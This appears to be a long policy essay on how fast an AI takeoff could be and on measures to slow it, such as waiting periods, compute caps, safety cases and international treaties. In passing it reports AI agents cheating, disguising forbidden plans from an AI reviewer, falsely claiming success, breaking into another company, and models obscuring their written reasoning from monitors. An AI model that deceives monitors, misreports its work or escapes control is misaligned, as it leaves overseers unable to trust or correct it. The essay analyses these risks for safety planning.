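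Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance is one in five. A reviewer who didn't notice the shared theory would be far too confident.

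Some AIs already mislead people deliberately, though none of the above requires them to. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. Most of these agents were rerunning a method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. The researchers excluded the cheating they found, so it didn't affect the methods they reported, but they warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

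Difficult problems may make cheating more likely. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. A lab that asks AI to solve alignment may also be setting it a task it can't complete, and a false claim of success would be much harder to detect than in programming. A model with hidden goals could do even more damage by deliberately passing those goals on to its successor.

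### The first critical try

MIRI's researchers also argue that this approach could fail even if each generation appears to make the next one safe. They say people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first AI that could take control if it tried. A lab can correct a weaker model after it fails, but it can't correct an AI that has already taken control. All the earlier evidence would come from models that couldn't take control, so a method could pass every test and still fail on the first model that could.

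The chain partly addresses this. If the steps are small, the first dangerous AI will closely resemble one that the lab has already studied. But a small gain in ability could still give the AI its first real opportunity to take control. A lab can stage a fake opportunity to see what a model does, though this works only if the model can't tell that it is a test. For this reason, Chen and colleagues rejected training data that made Opus more likely to recognise tests.

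The steps may also be large. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's position, points out that AI went from never beating the worst professional Go players to never losing to the best within a year. But Go may be a poor guide if Christiano is right that the jump came from a large lab entering a neglected field.

Good behaviour in current models doesn't show that later ones will be safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

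Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, also doubts current methods. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, unless they all fail for the same reason. In Patel's summary, the hope is that AI will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion.

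That could leave very little time for each generation to make the next one safe. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the transformer appeared nearly a decade ago. If each generation represented half a year of progress at the past pace, developers would go through about 18 generations in those six months, or one every ten days.

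## Whether the bet on gradual progress is sound

Iterative deployment, capability thresholds and automated alignment research all work less well the shorter takeoff is. A lab that relies on them is betting that its safety plan doesn't have to work in a takeoff of weeks or months. That bet would be sound if such a takeoff were too unlikely to plan for, or if no preparation for one would help.

The leading labs bet on gradual progress in the details of their policies, though they don't explicitly defend that bet. Anthropic, for example, allows itself three to six months between risk reports, which is longer than some fast-takeoff scenarios would last. Yet OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the final stages of takeoff would probably go quickly, and Google DeepMind considers in its plan what would happen if AI greatly accelerated research.

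### How unlikely a fast takeoff is

A takeoff of a few weeks looks unlikely because training a large model from scratch takes months, but a takeoff of several months is harder to dismiss. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 40% chance that full automation brings three years of progress within four months. That may be too high, and three years of progress may not be enough for a complete takeoff, but even half that estimate would be a one-in-five chance.

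The best evidence for a slower transition comes from how AI performs in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at the length of task that a model can finish 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as what OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as what Google sees. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

In a September 2026 note, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects much the same in other intellectual work, where people will hand over whatever they can specify as a task but will still have to do the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify.

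Both arguments support a late takeoff more strongly than a slow one. Once AI can do the hard-to-specify work too, it may do that work many times faster than people. The starting date is also very uncertain. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than Lifland and colleagues' estimate. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

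### Whether preparation would help

Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. He concludes that people need more time, rather than that planning for a fast takeoff is useless.

The timing of the work matters because a government could do very little during a six-week takeoff, but a lab could do a lot before it began. For example, OpenAI's existing monitors would have helped if it had run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, no matter how quickly its models were improving.

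In a 2014 article on takeoff speed and strategy, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that early safety research is most valuable if takeoff is fast. They expected a slow takeoff to alarm the public and attract perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know much better what kind of AI they were dealing with. In a fast takeoff, most of that extra work would never happen, so each early contribution would make up a larger share of the total.

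One extra researcher adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000. If the benefit is proportional to that percentage, the researcher achieves 100 times as much in the smaller field. Work aimed at a fast takeoff could then be worthwhile even if the chance of one were only 5%. The 100-fold estimate is generous, because early researchers may study the wrong kind of AI and produce nothing useful.

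A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's article objected that a fast takeoff was too unlikely to deserve so much attention. He thought the first people to shape society's response to a slow takeoff might have a lasting influence, and suggested focusing on takeoffs that last a few years. The article's argument is stronger now, because estimates of the chance of a fast takeoff have risen since.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing technical problems, but that nobody should assume one when choosing a strategy, because the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is. They also worried that drawing attention to recursive self-improvement would encourage people to build it. The same reasoning applies to a lab that assumes a slow takeoff. If that assumption leads the lab to automate research as quickly as it can, the lab makes a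 slow takeoff less likely.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, later argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that the speed of takeoff changes what safety researchers should work on. In his view, the danger in a fast takeoff never looks much more obvious than it already does, so people who are worried in advance have to do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems show many of the problems first, and companies fix them because they want working products. Safety researchers should then look for whatever the companies will neglect.

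Shlegeris had come to think that companies would adopt simple versions of several well-known safety methods anyway. One of these methods, having AI systems help people evaluate the next system, is now central to the labs' plans. So far, events have mostly fitted his description of a slow takeoff. But that could change if the last stages are fast, because some problems may appear only in models that arrive too late for anyone to study. These problems, such as an AI that behaves well until it has a real chance to take control, are probably the ones that most need work in advance.

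### The case for planning around gradual progress

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the bet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people have to turn each new method into products and then reorganise their work to use them. Since they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to plan for what would follow one.

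Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Better computer security, for example, helps against human criminals, malfunctioning AI and AI with goals of its own, so nobody has to predict which will come first. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands could fail completely if somebody stole or copied a model, and it would give a few companies a great deal of power in the meantime.

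There is a good case for spending most public effort on preparing for gradual change. Institutions usually respond better to problems they can see, and most resilience measures would be worth having even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

The weak point in the case for betting on gradual progress is the claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so that the speed of progress inside a lab matters little. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that labs are lightly regulated, very good at using AI and quick to adopt their own newest models. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories wouldn't hold back a feedback loop inside a lab, where AI speeds up AI research. The Hugging Face incident also counts against the claim, because the models that broke into another company were still being tested internally.

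Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. They also say that governments have done too little about resilience. Schools, hospitals and power grids still need better defences, and improving them requires many bodies to cooperate. In a takeoff of a few months, only the defences already in place would help, so resilience is one of the preparations that has to start earliest.

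In his September note, Narayanan, one of the leading defenders of the bet on gradual progress, still expects human work to limit the pace. But he writes that humans could lose control with "full RSI", in which AI builds its successors without people. This process could also make takeoff fast, and he thinks it is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a lab uses.

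### Idle chips

OpenAI had a different argument for moving quickly, that an early start would make takeoff slower. Many people at the company thought the safest combination was early AGI and a slow takeoff, according to a passage from OpenAI's 2023 statement quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and leave "less of a compute overhang".

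A compute overhang is a stock of chips that could suddenly make AI much more powerful once somebody finds the right method. Suppose researchers discover how to build a human-level AI researcher when the available chips can run 10,000 copies. To get a million copies, a lab has to buy more chips or make its software more efficient. If the same discovery comes years later, when the available chips can run a million copies, the lab can run that many immediately.

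Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) argues that if human researchers have already found the easy ways to make AI more efficient, a slightly superhuman AI can't use them to improve quickly. It would need more chips, and somebody would probably notice if it tried to buy a billion dollars' worth.

While Altman was raising money for chip manufacturing, commenters on LessWrong asked why a company worried about too many chips would try to get the world to make more. OpenAI's spending on computing power also grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, or roughly fiftyfold overall.

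These chips could contribute to a takeoff even though the company already uses them to train models and serve customers. A lab whose AI had learned to do research could take chips away from customers and use them to run AI researchers, and with fifty times as many chips it could run fifty times as many AI researchers. The build-out has therefore badly weakened the argument about chips. The argument about software holds up better, because every improvement that people find now is one fewer for AI to find quickly later.

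An early start also leaves less time to prepare. When Astral Codex Ten discussed OpenAI's statement, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. That cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight, although Astral Codex Ten said the forecasters had probably overreacted. An early start would have to add a lot of useful time during takeoff to make up for losing twelve years before it.

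Some people in the field wanted careful labs to build a lead and use it to slow down just before AI became dangerous. They thought researchers would learn more from a year spent studying powerful AI than from a year spent studying weak AI. Astral Codex Ten doubted that this plan would work, because rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months and because companies in a profitable race would have to become cautious at the right moment.

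### Working out the decision

Whether preparing for a fast takeoff is worthwhile depends on more than how likely one is. Preparation pays if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff, *L* is the loss if the lab is unprepared, *e* is the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and *c* is its cost. If *p* is 0.2, *L* is 100 and preparation averts a tenth of the loss, it is worth any cost up to 2.

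The table compares running existing monitors on all internal tests with slowing down, which requires a larger sacrifice but could avert more of the loss. A *p* of 0.2 is Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the chance of ten years' progress in the first year after full automation, and a *p* of 0.5 is closer to the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. The other numbers are invented. The table also assumes that if slowing down lets a less careful developer take the lead, the expected loss rises by as much as it would otherwise have fallen.

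| Preparation | Share of loss averted (*e*) | Cost (*c*) | Net gain if *p* is 0.2 | Net gain if *p* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing monitors on all internal tests | 5% | 0.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Slow down, with no chance that a careless rival takes the lead | 20% | 3 | +1 | +7 |
| Slow down, with a 25% chance | 10% | 3 | −1 | +2 |
| Slow down, with a 50% chance | 0% | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Slow down, with a 75% chance | −10% | 3 | −5 | −8 |

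Monitoring is worthwhile at both probabilities of a fast takeoff. Slowing down is also worthwhile at both if no careless rival is close behind, but with a 25% chance of losing the lead to one, it is worthwhile only at the higher probability. At a 50% chance of losing the lead, slowing down no longer helps, and at 75% it does harm. At 75%, it does more harm when a fast takeoff is more likely, because who leads matters more. Two people can therefore agree that takeoff will probably be fast and still disagree about whether a lab should slow down by itself.

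The size of the possible loss from a fast takeoff justifies only precautions that help. People who worry about extinction often say the loss is so large that even a small chance of it justifies almost any precaution, but a larger loss also magnifies the harm from a precaution that backfires. The size of the loss therefore can't settle whether a lab should slow down alone. It does greatly strengthen the case for measures that give rivals no advantage, such as better monitoring, because adopting them unnecessarily wastes only some money, while lacking them when they are needed could lead to a permanent loss.

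Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that it can be uncertain whether a policy would help or harm, as well as by how much. The last rows of the table show how much this uncertainty matters.

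Their objection is less damaging if a lab uses the formula to find the probability of a fast takeoff at which its decision would change. With these figures, monitoring is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 10%, so the lab doesn't need to know whether it is 20% or 50%. If slowing down carries a 25% chance of losing the lead, the threshold for doing so is 30%. That falls between 20% and 50%, so the lab would need a much better estimate.

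The formula also takes *p* as given, although the labs partly determine it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field, particularly in the short term. If every lab reasons like OpenAI, a fast takeoff becomes more likely even though none of them would have chosen it.

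The bet on gradual progress is therefore a poor reason to neglect preparation that takes little effort. It is a better reason for a lab not to slow down alone, but only if a less careful rival is close behind. An agreement that slowed the rival too would mostly remove this reason.

### What lab leaders said in September 2026

In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki says he strongly expects that AI can keep improving at its recent speed until it drives its own development, and that the next few years may bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hopes labs will regularly slow down by choice until they have shared safety standards.

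Pachocki is also losing confidence in one of OpenAI's main safeguards, which is reading a model's written reasoning. Models increasingly mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and labs do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. A lab that relied on this safeguard in a fast takeoff might find it much less effective than before.

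In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) says the strongest argument for continuing to build much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He calls this circular, because the proposed answer to dangerous AI is even more powerful AI. The argument could still be right, because if other developers will build dangerous AI anyway, slowing down could leave everyone else without a defence. But it becomes weaker if those developers slow down too.

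Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further about a week later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that labs must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He gave two reasons:

- AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation.
- The Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

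Amodei still thinks that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could therefore greatly reduce the risk. This is the old argument for saving a lead until it is most useful, and he thinks it is now time to use it.

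If those critical abilities are also 6 to 12 months away, labs would have to slow to between a third and a half of their current pace to gain one extra year, and to between a fifth and a third to gain two. By METR's estimate, halving Anthropic's speed would only return it to its old pace, so a cut of that size is less drastic than it sounds.

Both essays are evidence that institutions can adapt to what they see, as gradualists expect. The leaders of two competing labs responded publicly to new evidence within months. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk also reacted favourably to Amodei's proposal, which includes limits on the rate of progress. Acting on this agreement has been harder. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build, but its policy still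 didn't require it to slow down.

Karpf also doubts that the companies should regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It would benefit from a slowdown that kept the labs in their present order. That doesn't make Amodei's reasons wrong, but it gives outsiders good reason to want someone else to check whether the labs actually slow down.

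### Planning for an early takeoff and a late one

Mowshowitz proposes testing plans against more than one forecast. A good plan must work if superintelligence and full RSI arrive in 2027, and have a fallback if they take longer. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small change in acceleration can change their arrival date a lot.

A plan can fail because takeoff comes sooner or later than it assumes. Anthropic doubts that it can isolate its most important networks within the next one to two years, so a safety plan that depended on isolated networks would fail if takeoff came in 2027. A government, on the other hand, could act too early by imposing a one-year emergency halt with nothing to follow it. If takeoff then came in 2030, the halt would have ended long before, and the public might be less willing to accept another.

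Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar standard, although they expect a very different future. They want policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, incident reporting requirements, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could support all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend measures that don't pass Mowshowitz's test so easily, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download. This spreads power more widely but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They acknowledge this danger and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is reasonable if takeoff lasts for years, but in a takeoff of four months, a government might not be able to change course in time, and it couldn't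 recall a model that people had already downloaded.

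## Ways to slow the feedback loop

A government that couldn't change course during a four-month takeoff might still be able to lengthen it. The feedback loop needs AI that does research, chips to run experiments on, new methods, and training runs that turn those methods into new models. Restricting any of these should slow AI progress, though by very different amounts.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves without stopping it entirely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause because a country that stopped might have to start again in a worse position. But he complains that no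 one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

### Amodei's proposals

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which labs and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that someone can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
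3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
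3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full RSI.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the law.

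Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it has postponed its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the run won't start before January and that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails.

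### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a lab must do its research with older models. Amodei suggests a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, with an agency able to extend it substantially. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

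The AI Futures Project has modelled both versions. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays in reaching a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
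| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from AI it can no longer stop. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Häggström considers even that far too little, and six generations may be an overestimate, which would make the total shorter.

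His calculation assumes that progress stops completely during each wait. In practice, the lab would keep using its previous model and lose only the extra speed of the new one. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, the lab does as much in a 14-day wait as it would in a little over nine days with the new model, so it loses just under five days. Six such waits would delay it by about four weeks instead of 12. Häggström's endpoint also differs from SAR and TED-AI, so the two estimates don't measure exactly the same thing.

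A fixed wait holds a lab back more as progress speeds up, which helps explain why the delay to TED-AI is longer than the delay to SAR. The wait also sets a minimum time for each round of the loop. If labs could otherwise build 18 generations in six months, each helping to build the next, a 14-day wait would limit them to 13 such rounds and a 90-day wait to two. Progress within each round could still be fast, because the older models would keep working.

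To enforce the rule, an auditor needs to know which model worked on each research job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes detailed logs of what a lab's chips are doing, which could show this. The auditor would still have to decide what counts as capability research. If an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in software used for both safety tests and training, the fix may also speed up development of the next model.

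A lab could also avoid a wait by calling each improvement too small to count. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), describes a rule that would close this loophole by limiting the lab to AI no more capable than what it had a set number of months ago. The paper also describes a freeze, which would keep any model above a chosen level of ability out of AI research.

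The AI Futures Project recommends waiting longer than 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months, which would also delay when AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

### Delaying a training run

Postponing a training run probably slows the loop much less than a two-week wait does, even though it sounds like a bigger sacrifice. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

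The delay is so small because research continues. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and looking for better training methods, and the postponed run can use whatever it finds. Until the run starts, Anthropic can also use the chips reserved for it to do other research. The delay would be longer if the lab had to leave those chips idle or use them to serve customers.

A large training run occupies many chips for months, so an auditor with access to a lab's records could easily check that one hadn't begun. The auditor would find it harder to check that the lab hadn't called the first part of the run an experiment.

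The six-week delay may still be useful for safety. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic finishes a safeguard in that time, the next model will be safer even if takeoff comes only three days later.

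### Caps on computing power for research

A cap on research computing limits a lab's experiments, its training runs and the number of AI researchers it can run. The AI Futures Project's Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The lab could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or do safety research.

In their example, a lab spends 64% of its computing power on capability research before the cap. Going from 64% to 15% is a cut of about 4.3 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

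labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

If the cap reduced only computing power, progress would run at about half its former speed. If AI did nearly all the research, the cap would also reduce labour, because AI researchers run on the same chips, and progress would fall to just under a quarter of its former speed.

A percentage cap allows more computing for AI research as a lab buys more chips. If the lab's total computing power grew 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending on it did between 2022 and 2025, 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the original total after about 13 months. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay. To slow progress for longer, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap as a fixed amount. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests limiting spending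 on AI research to 10% of total computing spending at the end of 2026, or even to zero.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Dean and Larsen propose that each company record every job run on its chips, including the user, the hours, and the code or data involved. People and AI would classify the jobs, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of the projects it calls non-capability work.

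A lab could cheat by renting chips that don't appear in its records, or by labelling capability research as safety research. It could also train new models on the answers it produces for customers, so that serving customers contributes to research. Dean and Larsen say their basic method wouldn't hold up against this kind of cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing power, a lab with a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

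An earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoids some of these arguments over labels. Labs would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for secret work. They would also publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a lab would have little reason to hide a valuable capability project where its competitors could read the results.

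Tadepalli's analysis of METR's findings slightly strengthens the case for a cap. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. Accounting for this brings his estimate of AI's share below half. If he is right, a rule that restricted only the use of new models would miss much of the acceleration.

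elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as long waiting periods, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, once AI does most of the work.

What a lab does with the freed chips matters too. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In his main example, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. These results depend on his assumptions about how much computing power can improve safety. If people still have to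 do much of the safety work, more chips will help less and more time will help more.

### Approval tied to a safety case

The measures above slow safe and dangerous research alike. Safety-case-based pacing would instead require a lab to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it, and to stop development if they aren't convinced. Amodei's fifth principle is similar. The delay could range from nothing to years, depending on how long the lab takes to make its case.

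Westover argues against relying on this method now because he thinks it would act too late and miss dangers that arise before deployment, such as the theft of a lab's algorithms. He also argues that rivals are more likely to believe a lab is serious if it slows down now than if it promises to stop later.

His most important objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to say yes, so they might approve dangerous models and give the public false confidence. A cap is crude, but an auditor can check it by counting chip hours.

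Some of these objections are weaker against Amodei's version, which would let the government block training as well as deployment and would require better security. Lifland accepts that it would still depend on difficult judgements about risk, but he thinks the government should have the power to block models because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement.

The best reply to the case for caps comes from the AI Futures Project itself. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. A lab under a cap can still build a dangerous model later. Unlike a cap, a risk limit would reward a lab for choosing a safer method, even one ten times less efficient. It would also let labs advance when they had good evidence of safety, so researchers could use better AI to study the next problem.

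Their example limit was a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That adds up to about 11% over a year, so even a well-run system could permit great danger if the government set the limit too high. Since nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, it seems sensible to start with a cap or a long waiting period and move to risk-based rules as measurements improve.

### A stop to algorithmic research

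Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking as a private citizen, wants labs to stop improving their pretraining and reinforcement learning methods until they can protect those methods from theft. He expects the security work to take at least several months, and possibly six to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

His argument is partly about competition with China. Discovering a better algorithm gives the US little lasting advantage if a rival can steal it. Theft during an intelligence explosion would be worse. According to Patel's summary, the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong, because China would have the same AI.

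If labs completely stopped improving their methods, the software loop would break, however many AI researchers they had. But they could still train larger models with their existing methods as they bought more chips.

It would also be very hard to verify, because researchers can think of new ideas anywhere and test some of them on a few chips. Auditors could look for experiments in a lab's computing records, interview researchers and compare each new model's training code with the previous model's. They would probably notice a large research programme sooner than one good idea.

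Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but so far they don't.

### Plans A, S and B

Several proposals would slow or stop AI development worldwide. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a verified agreement between the US and China under which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

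Under Plan A, companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should share everything except the finished models, so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework". Axios' *First look* (2026) also quotes his co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Both know governments may well ignore the plan.

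Plan S would stop development instead of slowing it. MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the treaty, which could last for decades. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times as many.
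- Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Countries ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

The research ban exists because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on training ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations could in five years match what a run of 10<sup>24</sup> achieves today, and it would be too small to need approval. A single discovery could also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, for example, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

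To verify compliance, governments would track chips from the factory, inspect data centres and use their intelligence services to look for hidden ones. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which would make verification easier. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, other efforts to disrupt their projects.

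Plan S has become harder to carry out since its publication in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI before it could substantially automate AI research, because after that a treaty would also have to control how people run existing models. METR's findings suggest that AI already provides much of the acceleration at one lab, so inspectors might now have to check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

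The choice between stopping AI development and continuing it slowly under supervision depends largely on how long an agreement would last. If countries would keep to it for decades, stopping gives researchers the most time. If it would probably collapse within ten years, slow development might leave the world better prepared when the race resumed.

Lifland would start with a US pause on AI research, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China insists on racing, the fallback is Plan B, in which the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down. Westover describes this as sabotaging China to gain time for safety work. Sabotage could easily provoke retaliation against American data centres, and it would make a later agreement much less likely.

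### Whether a rival would take the lead

The main objection to any slowdown is that others will continue. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. In November 2026, Westover put the American lead at several months, but he thinks it is more secure than it looks because Chinese labs make much of their progress by following American ones.

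That dependence matters a great deal. Suppose the US is six months ahead, both countries have been advancing at the same pace, and the US then halves its speed:

| China's speed afterwards, compared with before | Time until China catches up | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 months |
| 25% slower | 24 months | 12 months |
| 40% slower | 5 years | 2½ years |

If China doesn't slow down, the US can gain no more time than the length of its lead, however sharply it cuts its own pace. The delays that the AI Futures Project estimates for a 60- to 90-day waiting period would just fit within a six-month lead, but the delay of about a year from a 15% cap would not. The cap would be workable only if China also slowed down or the US could accept falling somewhat behind.

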